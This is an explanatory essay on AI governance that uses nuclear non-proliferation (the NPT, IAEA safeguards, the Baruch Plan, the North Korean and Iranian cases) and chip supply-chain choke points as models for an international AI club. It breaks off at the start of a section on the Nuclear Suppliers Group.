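# Nuclear Clubs and Semiconductor Alliances as Models for Governing AI

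## Why nuclear and chip controls are used as models for AI

Nuclear technology and advanced computer chips both have civilian and military uses, and in both fields groups of states control who may obtain the means of production. The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) gives states without the bomb access to peaceful nuclear technology if they renounce nuclear weapons and admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). This decade, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and the Netherlands and Japan have joined it in restricting sales of the machines that make them. Governments, AI companies and researchers often propose governing advanced AI in the same way, through a club of states that controls a scarce input, inspects how others use it and shuts out those who break the rules.

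In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, cited the creation of the IAEA as a precedent in testimony to the US Senate, as the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich recounts in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. Calls for an "IAEA for AI" have been common since. Much of the model's appeal is that both technologies depend on physical inputs. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) points out that a nuclear explosive requires enriched uranium or plutonium, that an advanced AI model requires specialised chips, and that few actors have either on the necessary scale. Klyman and Piliero see no other important similarities.

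### What advanced AI is made from

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) divides the technical ingredients of AI into data, algorithms and compute. Data are the text, images and other examples from which a model learns. Algorithms are the software procedures that determine the model's structure and how it learns. Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI models, which for the largest models means thousands of specialised chips in buildings with large power supplies and cooling systems. Skilled people put these ingredients together.

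An AI model is a network of simple processing units, and each connection between them has a numerical strength, or weight. During training, software passes billions or trillions of examples through the network, measures the error in the output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The final weights make up the trained model, and anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, copy and modify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 experts, estimates that the stage of training that uses the most computing power takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Running a single copy of the finished model takes far fewer chips and far less money.

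Compute is the easiest of these ingredients for a government to control, and Sastry and colleagues give four reasons. Large clusters of chips draw so much power that outsiders can detect them. A chip is a physical object, so a seller can withhold it from a buyer, whereas data, algorithms and weights are files that people can copy. Inspectors can count chips and measure their speed. Finally, very few firms can make them. Sastry and colleagues rate each ingredient as high, medium or low on these four properties. Compute rates high on all of them. Data, algorithms and skilled people rate high on none, and a trained model rates high only on the concentration of its suppliers. The ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but they explain why proposals for an AI club so often begin with hardware.

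### Who makes the chips

Making an AI chip takes companies in several countries. Nvidia, an American firm, designs most of them but manufactures none, and the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes chips only to other firms' designs (Fortune, 2024). AMD also sells AI chips, and Broadcom, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), designs them jointly with large data-centre operators such as Google.

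TSMC's factories print the circuits onto thin silicon wafers with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), the wafers come from suppliers such as Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, and Japanese firms are also important in photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings that take the pattern. TSMC then mounts the finished processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron, a step called advanced packaging. Other firms build the packaged chips into servers, which cloud companies install in data centres.

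A step in a supply chain that very few firms or states can perform is a choke point. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures how narrow each step is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which competition authorities use to judge mergers. It is 10,000 times the sum of the squares of the suppliers' market shares:

HHI = 10,000 × Σ sᵢ²

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration, a market with ten equal suppliers scores 1,000, one with two equal suppliers scores 5,000, and a monopoly scores 10,000. American agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The figures below are mostly market shares for 2025. For gallium, a metal used in chips, the shares are by country, not by firm.

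| Step | Leading suppliers, after Akimitsu | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud services | Three largest firms, 63% | 1,410 |
| Chip-design software | Three largest firms, 74% | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, 100% | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
| Gallium production | China, 99% | 9,804 |
| EUV lithography | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 |

The use of frontier models scores only about 1,150 on the same scale, so a government that wants to deal with few parties has reason to look at the hardware. A buyer who loses access to ASML's EUV lithography machines has no other supplier, and the technology took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Even favoured customers have to wait. Shilov (2026), in *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*, reported that demand would probably exceed supply in 2027 and 2028 and that customers were eager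 to place orders as far ahead as 2030.

Akimitsu also shows why the power of a choke point comes from withholding an input rather than raising its price. Under standard assumptions, if an input makes up one per cent of a chip's cost, a ten per cent rise in its price raises that cost by about a tenth of one per cent. Gallium's share is negligible, so charging more for it would hardly raise a chipmaker's costs, but a chipmaker without gallium cannot make the chips that need it. China began requiring licences to export gallium in 2023 and banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024. Western states and their allies hold most of the choke points in chipmaking, but not all of those in the materials it depends on.

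Ownership of the finished chips is lopsided too. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies held just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad.

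*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that every scheme for governing AI through chips depends on the present concentration of manufacturing. That concentration may not last, since China is spending heavily to end it. The paper cites one assessment that puts Chinese chipmaking generations behind in areas such as EUV lithography, and another that describes Chinese chips as approaching parity with recent Western designs. Both could be true, since a country may be able to design a good chip but struggle to make it in quantity. Epoch AI finds that Huawei has already overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI compute inside China, at least by rated speed.

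### How a technology club works

An export control is a national rule that requires a government licence before an item can leave the country or change hands abroad. A state acting alone can deny a buyer an item only if no other state will sell it. If one seller insists on inspections and another does not, the buyer will choose the second. In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, Gheorghe (2019) bases a theory of how nuclear weapons spread on this problem. In the theory, suppliers sell to buyers while "thwarters", powers that oppose the trade, try to stop them. If no cartel regulates transfers, the theory holds, more suppliers enter the market, competition increases and the technology spreads. The usual remedy is a supplier group, in which states that sell a sensitive technology agree on common rules for selling it.

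A technology club turns such rules into a bargain. (Scholars already speak of nuclear and space "clubs", as in *Sneaking through raising walls* (2024).) The members hold something that outsiders need, agree on the conditions for sharing it, and watch for cheating. An outsider has a reason to join only while access, less the burden of the conditions, is worth more than what it could get by buying from a non-member, smuggling, or building the technology itself. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) applies this reasoning to AI with a proposed "Secure Chips Agreement". Its members would forbid the use of their best chips for excessively risky training runs and would withhold such chips from states that stayed out.

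The bargain has two built-in weaknesses. Each member can profit by secretly selling to outsiders, and these sales become more valuable the more faithfully other members comply. Exclusion also gives outsiders a reason to develop a substitute, and if they succeed, the club has nothing left to offer. The Takshashila Institution's *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes* (2026) accordingly treats denial as a continuing contest in which each side adapts to the other. *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994), from the US Congress's former research office, the Office of Technology Assessment, offers a realistic standard of success: export controls cannot completely block the spread of weapons, but they make a weapons programme more expensive and difficult, which gives other measures more time to work.

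Clubs also differ in how open they are. CoCom, the Western committee that coordinated Cold War export controls, worked out of public view and targeted particular countries. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced it after 1994, is open to virtually any state, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls—International Coordination*. This matters for AI because a club formed to hold back a named rival cannot offer that rival membership as an inducement, as an open club can, and so gives it little reason to accept the club's conditions.

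### What researchers take from the nuclear comparison

By 2025, enough scholars had looked to nuclear history for guidance on AI to justify a systematic review. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that deal mainly with AI risk or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear domain. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language work that combined artificial intelligence with terms such as "nonproliferation", "IAEA" and "atoms for peace", and then followed up reference lists. The review excludes works that did not engage closely with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only argued for extending existing agreements to particular uses of AI, such as autonomous weapons.

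Hatz sorts them into four problem areas. The first is the early development of a transformative technology, where several researchers study the Baruch Plan, the American proposal after the Second World War to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it, according to one interpretation because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The second is international security and strategy, where some researchers adapt deterrence theory and others propose controlling chips as governments control uranium. The third is international institutions and agreements, where the main model is the IAEA, though most of these analyses stress the model's limits. The fourth is domestic safety regulation, where researchers borrow from nuclear power licensing, liability law and accident reporting, and are fairly optimistic.

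The review's central finding is that scholars use nuclear history as more than a template to copy. They borrow concepts from it, such as deterrence and stability, to describe rivalry over AI. They also draw warnings from it, such as the Baruch Plan, which suggests that rivals will reject a scheme that locks in one country's lead. The history also makes bold options respectable, because serious people proposed international control of atomic energy in the 1940s, and a scholar today can therefore discuss an international monopoly over compute without sounding absurd. Hatz answers critics who reject the comparison because the two technologies differ by arguing that none of these uses requires them to be closely alike.

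The review's answer is good but limited. The review included only authors who had set out to learn from the nuclear case, so it is unsurprising that they found it useful, and it does not test whether their lessons are right. Anyone who wants to copy an institution still has to show that the conditions that made it work are present for AI.

Critics and defenders of the comparison can also get the nuclear history wrong. Klyman and Piliero argue that non-proliferation had the advantage of clear lines between peaceful and military use, and that AI has none. Röhrlich replies to arguments of this kind that most nuclear crises involved a dispute over where the line lay, and that states drew it through long political, legal and technical negotiation. The first international nuclear authority took more than a decade to build, so the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki was not enough to make leaders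 act quickly. Even then, governments adopted the instruments they could agree on rather than those with the fewest loopholes. If Röhrlich is right, the lack of a ready-made line for AI is a weaker objection than it first appears, though a line for AI might still be much harder to draw and police.

### Four questions for every case

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological security and on export controls by their purpose, core powers, governance structure and instances of non-compliance. For technology clubs, slightly different questions are more useful: what the club controlled and who held it, why states joined, how members detected cheating, and what happened to the cheaters.

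The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes stricter limits on chipmaking equipment than on chips, because a country that acquires the equipment can keep making chips for years after leaving the agreement. Private companies hold most of the AI chips and the machines that make them, whereas states held most of the dangerous nuclear technology when the present nuclear order took shape. A club of governments therefore has to bind its own companies before it can bind anyone else.

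States may join for supplies, for security or under pressure, and a member's reasons affect how it behaves once circumstances change. According to one study in Hatz's review, the NPT became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading further. Even a founder can have mixed motives. President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" proposal, which led to the IAEA, offered to share civilian technology and limit weapons, but Röhrlich also sees it as an attempt to shape the new world order and draw public attention away from the military uses of nuclear technology.

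Detection depends on verification, the means by which parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it, and verification is a political matter as well as a technical one. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in the test-ban talks of early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Seismographs could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, and an inspector who could settle the matter could also spy. Each figure was a government's judgement of how much doubt it could accept, not a technical expert's estimate. The treaty the two sides signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

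Penalties for cheating can range from closer inspection to the loss of trade, but they do little good if they come too late. A centrifuge hall or a chip factory takes years to build, which leaves time to respond. AI may leave much less time. Daley observes that monitors get no warning if they discover a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the finished model.

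## The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors

In March 1946 a group of experts that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer advised the US State Department that inspection alone could not keep atomic energy peaceful. Their proposal, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, was to take the dangerous work out of national hands. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe how it would have worked. A United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, would own every uranium mine and every plant that made material for a bomb, and would run its own reactors and laboratories. Governments could still build power stations, under licence and inspection, and the authority would supply them with "denatured" material that nobody could use in a weapon. (Experts of the time believed that this was technically possible. It is not.)

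The planners also wanted the authority to spread its plants among several countries in a "strategic balance", so that each side would still have some on its soil if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would continue its atomic work until the authority existed, then hand over its bombs, materials and factories in phases. According to a history by Los Alamos National Laboratory, enforcement would have depended more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment.

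### The Baruch Plan

Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, changed the scheme before he presented it on 14 June 1946. Williams (2005) quotes his opening words: "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead." Baruch left mining and refining to private companies. He demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, which could include atomic attack, and an end to the Security Council veto in atomic matters. He also wanted the plan to begin with a survey of Soviet resources. Zaidi and Dafoe see a hidden American veto in that sequence, because the Soviet Union would have revealed its secrets at the outset, while the United States would have given up little in the early stages and could have withdrawn without losing much. Baruch may have made the changes partly to avoid looking like a "messenger boy" for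 the earlier report.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order on 19 June. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect, so in practice the United States would disarm first. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. Baruch fought hardest over the veto, although Zaidi and Dafoe think it was probably worthless strategically, because the only real sanction after a breakdown would have been the threat of war. The dispute over who would disarm first was harder to resolve. When Baruch's plan came to a vote in December 1946, ten states voted in favour. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

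In Zaidi and Dafoe's judgement, there were more than enough reasons for the plan to fail. Mistrust had been growing since early 1945, and the two governments had conflicting interests around the world. By mid-1946 American officials had given up whatever hope they had in international control and kept negotiating for its propaganda value. Soviet officials also wanted propaganda, and hoped to learn about the American programme. Meanwhile, the United States kept building bombs and the Soviet Union kept trying to build one. Boudreaux and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, in a 2025 study summarised by Hatz, put more weight on the plan's terms, which Soviet leaders read as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

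If the plan failed mainly because of its terms, a fairer sequence might have saved it, and designers of later schemes should concentrate on fairness. But no redrafting would have helped if Zaidi and Dafoe are right. Gromyko's recollection supports them. He wrote some forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up a Soviet bomb, in a passage Carl Robichaud quotes in the magazine Asterisk. Still, historians have written much less about the Soviet side than the American one, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn against relying too much on the outcome of a single episode.

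The United States also had little time to trade away its monopoly. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior American science policymakers, had advised that other countries could catch up within four years. Later American intelligence estimates allowed more time. A report in 1949 gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union ended the monopoly a few months later, when it tested one in August 1949.

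### The bargain of 1968

When governments returned to the problem in the 1960s, they gave up the idea of international ownership and settled for inspecting national programmes. By then many countries had such programmes. The United States had shared civilian reactors widely through Atoms for Peace, and several countries were planning or building plants that could also make bomb fuel. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, observed in 1960 that every country physically able to make atomic weapons had so far done so. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have a military nuclear capability by the 1970s. He was drawing on a secret study from his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, which named eight states that might acquire the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. McNamara expected that the cost might fall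 by a factor of two to five after that, and that many more countries could follow.

When serious negotiations began in Geneva in 1965, the United States and the Soviet Union were each vulnerable to nuclear attack by the other, which Boudreaux and colleagues regard as a condition for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but for different reasons. The Soviet Union worried above all about a West German bomb, while the United States worried about losing control of crises to its allies. The treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970.

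The treaty's main articles form an exchange. Under Article I, the nuclear-weapon states agree not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone and not to help any other state make them. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, so only the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China qualify. Under Article II, all other members agree not to receive, make or acquire nuclear weapons.

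Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities, under an agreement it negotiates with the agency. Safeguards are the measurements, seals, cameras and inspections the agency uses to check that the material stays in peaceful use. The article also forbids members to export nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for processing it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards cover the material. Supplier states later had to draw up a common list of the goods this rule covers.

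Article IV rewards members with an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and a promise of the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. It also creates the treaty's largest gap. A member may enrich uranium or separate plutonium, the two hardest steps toward a bomb, as long as the purpose is peaceful and inspectors can see the work. A state can therefore follow every rule and still come within what Robichaud calls "a screw's turn" of a weapon.

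In return for other members forgoing nuclear weapons, the nuclear-weapon states promised under Article VI to "pursue negotiations in good faith" towards an end to the arms race and towards disarmament. The article sets no deadline. By Robichaud's figure, the United States and the Soviet Union still had 57,000 weapons aimed at each other when the Cold War ended, and many members without the bomb believe the nuclear powers never kept their Article VI promise.

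Article X allows a member to leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The member must explain those events to the other parties and to the Security Council, but it needs nobody's consent. The article also set an initial term of 25 years for the treaty, which the members extended indefinitely in 1995. The treaty contains no penalties, so punishment depends on the IAEA's statute and on the Security Council, where the five recognised nuclear powers hold vetoes.

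### Guarantees and pressure

Few of the states that could have built a bomb in the 1960s gave up the option for reactor technology alone. Many were allies of a superpower and also received protection, which the treaty does not mention. The United States reiterated its promises to defend allies in Europe and Asia that went without nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions within the Warsaw Pact. Robichaud calls these arrangements transactional because an ally had to forgo the bomb to receive protection. He cites archival research by the historian Jonathan Hunt, who found that separate bargains inside the alliances accompanied the treaty's "grand bargain."

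As part of the guarantee, American nuclear weapons stayed in West Germany under American control, which Washington considered compatible with Article I. Washington also pressured allies that tried to keep open the option of building their own weapons. In 1976 South Korea dropped its plan to buy a French plant for separating plutonium after the United States threatened to reconsider the wider relationship, and American officials later forced Taiwan to shut down weapons-related research. Washington could cite the treaty as a legal standard in these disputes, but its leverage came from its allies' dependence on American troops, trade and reactor fuel.

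States outside the alliances faced cruder pressure. The UN authorised sanctions against Iraq, Iran and North Korea, and Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. Sanctions have a mixed record against states already determined to build a bomb, though Robichaud thinks the prospect of sanctions has deterred other states.

### How safeguards work

The standard safeguards agreement aims to provide timely detection of any diversion of a significant quantity of nuclear material, and to deter diversion through the risk of early detection. The IAEA defines both "significant" and "timely" numerically. A significant quantity is the approximate amount from which a state could make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. *The Prospects and Limitations of the Nuclear-AI Analogy* (Kamel, 2024) gives the main values as 8 kg of plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope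 that sustains a chain reaction. The uranium figure applies to highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent uranium-235. The IAEA bases its time goals on how quickly a state could convert each material into the metal parts of a weapon.

| Material | Significant quantity | Detect diversion within |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | one month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | one month |
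| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | one year |

These figures are planning conventions. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and a skilled designer could manage with less.

The state first declares all its nuclear material and sends the agency the design of each facility. Inspectors compare the design with the building so that they know every route by which material could leave. The operator then divides the facility into areas, keeps an account of the material in each by measuring whatever enters or leaves, and reports the changes through its government to the agency in Vienna. About once a year, the operator stops work and measures all the nuclear material on site.

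Inspectors check these books against the material. At an ordinary power station this is fairly easy, because the fuel comes in large numbered assemblies that an inspector can count. A plant that handles powder, gas or liquid is much harder. Some material clings to pipes and filters, some goes out with the waste, and every instrument has an error. The accountants therefore calculate the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

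MUF = opening stock + inputs − outputs − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,950 kg and ends with 510 kg. The material unaccounted for is 40 kg, nominally enough for five bombs. That plutonium may be missing, or the discrepancy may come from measurement error. The figure is seldom exactly zero in a real plant, so inspectors need to know how large a discrepancy error alone could produce.

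Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to handle about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. If measurements at a plant that size are uncertain by 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. If the error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 80 kg, the agency would have to ignore any discrepancy below about 132 kg to limit false alarms to one year in twenty. It would then have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a theft only if the theft reached about 263 kg, nearly 33 significant quantities.

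More frequent accounting helps only if the material is stolen quickly. Each monthly balance covers 667 kg, so the uncertainty falls to 6.7 kg, and by the same calculation the smallest theft that can be reliably detected is about 22 kg. An operator who removed two-thirds of a kilogram each month, a tenth of the monthly uncertainty, would have 8 kg within a year. If the instruments always err in the same direction, adding up the monthly balances does not reveal the loss either.

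The agency therefore uses seals and cameras as well as arithmetic. Inspectors put numbered seals on containers they have measured, and cameras record activity in storage halls and around reactors. An intact seal means nobody has opened the container, so inspectors do not have to measure its contents again. The agency calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge". If the record is broken because a camera fails or a government removes the seals, inspectors have to measure the stock again, and they may never recover the full history of material that has moved in the meantime.

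Routine inspections take place at agreed points in declared facilities. The agency can also ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but it cannot force a state to admit its inspectors. If a state refuses, or cannot explain a discrepancy in its nuclear material accounts, the director general informs the 35-country Board of Governors. The board can find the state in non-compliance and report it to the Security Council, which alone can impose sanctions on behalf of all UN members.

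### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq joined the treaty in 1969, and inspectors regularly checked its declared material. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with special powers from the Security Council found a large covert weapons programme, some of it at sites that the routine inspectors had been visiting. Iraq had left some material undeclared, though the accounts for most of the declared material had not been falsified. The agency had checked whether declarations were correct but had few means of checking whether they were complete. In the same period it learned that Romania and North Korea had secretly separated plutonium.

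The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, whose model text its board approved in 1997. A state that accepts it must report much more of its nuclear activity, including uranium mining, research that involves no nuclear material, and the manufacture of parts for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors may visit undeclared places on as little as 24 hours' notice and wipe surfaces with cloths to collect microscopic particles. Enrichment and plutonium separation leave characteristic traces, so even long after the equipment is gone, a laboratory can often determine from these samples what was done in a room.

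This was a large improvement, but the protocol is voluntary, so a government with something to hide can decline it, as Iran did after twice applying it without ratifying it. The protocol was in force in about 140 states when Robichaud wrote. The basic agreement, which failed in Iraq, therefore remains the only one that binds every non-nuclear-weapon state in the treaty.

### North Korea's withdrawal

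In North Korea, safeguards worked, but governments could not agree on what to do next. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until 1992, years after the treaty's deadline. Within months, inspectors found that its declaration was false. It had reported separating a small amount of plutonium once, but chemical analysis of samples pointed to several separations. In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection of two waste sites. North Korea refused, and in March it announced it would leave the treaty.

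In 1993 North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the treaty one day before the three months' notice ran out. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002 after American officials accused North Korea of a secret uranium enrichment effort. North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of that year. In January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. It tested a nuclear device in October 2006.

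Other members never settled whether the withdrawal was valid, and the Security Council did not punish the withdrawal itself. It imposed sanctions after the first nuclear test. North Korea had received the benefits of membership, cheated, and then invoked the treaty's own withdrawal clause. It is the only country to have joined the treaty as a non-nuclear-weapon state and later built the bomb. Even so, more than thirteen years passed between the inspectors' first findings and the test, which is a long warning for any verification system. Governments used part of that time well, since the freeze at the declared plutonium plants held for eight years.

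### The strikes on Iran

Like North Korea's case, Iran's began with undeclared activity. The board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006. The council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear work, then imposed several rounds of sanctions. A 2015 agreement suspended the sanctions in exchange for limits on enrichment and closer inspection. The United States left the agreement in 2018, Iran exceeded the limits, and the sanctions returned in 2025.

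On 12 June 2025 the IAEA board found Iran in non-compliance because it had not cooperated with an investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that morning, as Reuters reported in *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States later joined the twelve-day campaign, which destroyed or badly damaged all three Iranian enrichment plants then known to be operating. At the end of June, Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

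The most important loss was information about Iran's enriched uranium. The bombing set back Iran's capacity to enrich, but it also led to the end of the inspections that had tracked its existing stock. Before the strikes, the IAEA put Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent at 440.9 kg, which the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, estimated would be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran enriched it further (ABC News, *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*, 2026). That stock contains roughly 265 kg of uranium-235, or a little over ten significant quantities, which is consistent with Grossi's estimate. Iran has not told the agency what became of the uranium.

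A second war began on 28 February 2026 and brought further strikes on nuclear sites. In June the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum, and Grossi expected inspections to go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Inspections did not resume at the bombed sites. On 9 September the board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. Russia, China and Niger voted against. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the council is unlikely to act because Russia and China can veto any resolution. The veto, which Baruch and Gromyko argued over eighty years earlier, still limits how the council can respond when inspectors report a breach.

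Iran disputes the charge. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, attributed the alleged non-compliance to the American and Israeli attacks. That is a fair explanation of why inspectors lost access to the bombed plants, but it cannot explain the finding of 12 June 2025, which came a day before the first bombs and concerned older questions. Iran's ambassador to the agency also told the board that safe access was "materially impossible", whereas the four Western powers that sponsored the resolution cite Grossi's repeated statements that no technical obstacle remains.

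Little had changed by late November 2026. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station. The agency still does not know exactly where the Isfahan enrichment plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. It has asked Iran for "incremental steps", but on 29 November Iran's nuclear chief ruled out inspections of attacked sites while the agency refuses to condemn the strikes (PressTV, *Iran's nuclear chief*, 2026). President Masoud Pezeshkian has offered verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement, so Iran is now bargaining with access.

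Governments that fear an Iranian bomb can argue that after years of inspection Iran still had ten bombs' worth of near-weapons-grade uranium, and that no vote in Vienna could remove it. A government deciding whether to admit inspectors can see that two nuclear-armed states, one of them a founding sponsor of the treaty, bombed facilities under safeguards. Iran is a poor example of a compliant member, but if other states conclude that admitting inspectors gives no protection from attack, they will have less reason to admit them.

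### The 2026 Review Conference

The treaty's members meet about every five years to review how it is working and try to agree on a final document by consensus. Diplomats from 130 states met in New York in April and May 2026 but failed to agree on one. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) traces the final impasse largely to a paragraph stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. American delegates insisted on keeping it, according to diplomats who spoke anonymously. Iran rejected it and objected that the drafters had removed a passage condemning the attacks on its facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the draft forward.

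The 11th NPT Review Conference was the third in a row to fail. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, sees each failure as a deadlock over one regional dispute, and argues that the conferences should not focus on such disputes even if they cannot ignore them. Viet, who called a third failure "disastrous for this regime", said the Iran paragraph was a very important difficulty in the text but not the only one.

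That may be too strong, because members remain bound by the treaty when a review conference fails, inspectors keep working wherever governments admit them, and delegates from across the membership defended the treaty in New York. The failures do more harm to the bargain between the five recognised nuclear powers and the other members. Review conferences are the main occasion for states without the bomb to press those five about disarmament, and none has produced an agreed result since 2010.

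### Did the treaty limit the spread?

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the five the treaty recognises, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Kennedy's warning of 15 to 25 by the 1970s was far too high. McNamara's list was more accurate than its reputation suggests, since four of his eight candidates, China, Israel, India and South Africa, built the bomb. But only China and Israel had done so by 1973, and South Africa dismantled its six weapons in 1989. The other four, Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany, never built one. The wave McNamara expected to follow did not come. After India's test in 1974, the CIA listed ten further states with the potential and the motive, and only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea went on to acquire weapons.

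The treaty deserves less credit than a comparison of members and non-members suggests. Robichaud names six states besides France and China that declined to join in the early years: Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa. Four of them built the bomb, compared with one of the more than 180 countries that have belonged to the treaty as non-nuclear-weapon states. But a government that wanted a bomb had every reason to stay out, and one that had already decided against it lost little by signing. Argentina and Brazil gave up their programmes and opened their plants to each other's inspectors before either joined, and South Africa destroyed its weapons before signing.

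Robichaud thinks the treaty played a smaller part at first than it did later. He compares it in its early years to "a white picket fence", more a signal than a barrier. Alliances made a bomb less useful, while export rules, safeguards and the threat of sanctions or attack made one harder and riskier to pursue, especially after India's test. Most countries weighed these considerations and decided against it. He thinks the norm against acquiring nuclear weapons may matter more than any of these factors. That is hard to test, because a government that obeys the norm behaves the same way as one that never wanted the bomb. Gheorghe's market theory instead suggests crediting the suppliers, whose cooperation from the mid-1970s made the technology harder to buy. The supplier rules, the growth in the treaty's membership and renewed American pressure on allies all came within a few years of one another,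 so timing alone cannot separate their effects.

The treaty changed how a government had to pursue a bomb. A country outside it, such as India, could build one openly, but a member had to hide the work, as Iraq did, or leave, as North Korea did. Either course took extra time and, once noticed, alerted other countries. By joining the treaty and a regional nuclear-weapon-free zone, such as the one Latin American states created in 1967, a country could also reassure rival neighbours that they did not need a bomb of their own. Countries without a superpower ally could not get that reassurance from a superpower's guarantee.

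These effects built up slowly. Robichaud concludes that weak first rules for AI are no cause for despair, because governments can strengthen them after warnings, as they did with the nuclear rules after the Indian test and the discovery in Iraq. Strengthening the nuclear rules took three decades. Governments could take that long because making bomb material remained slow, expensive and confined to a few kinds of plant, so a state that slipped past the early rules still had years of difficult work ahead.

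## The Nuclear Suppliers Group

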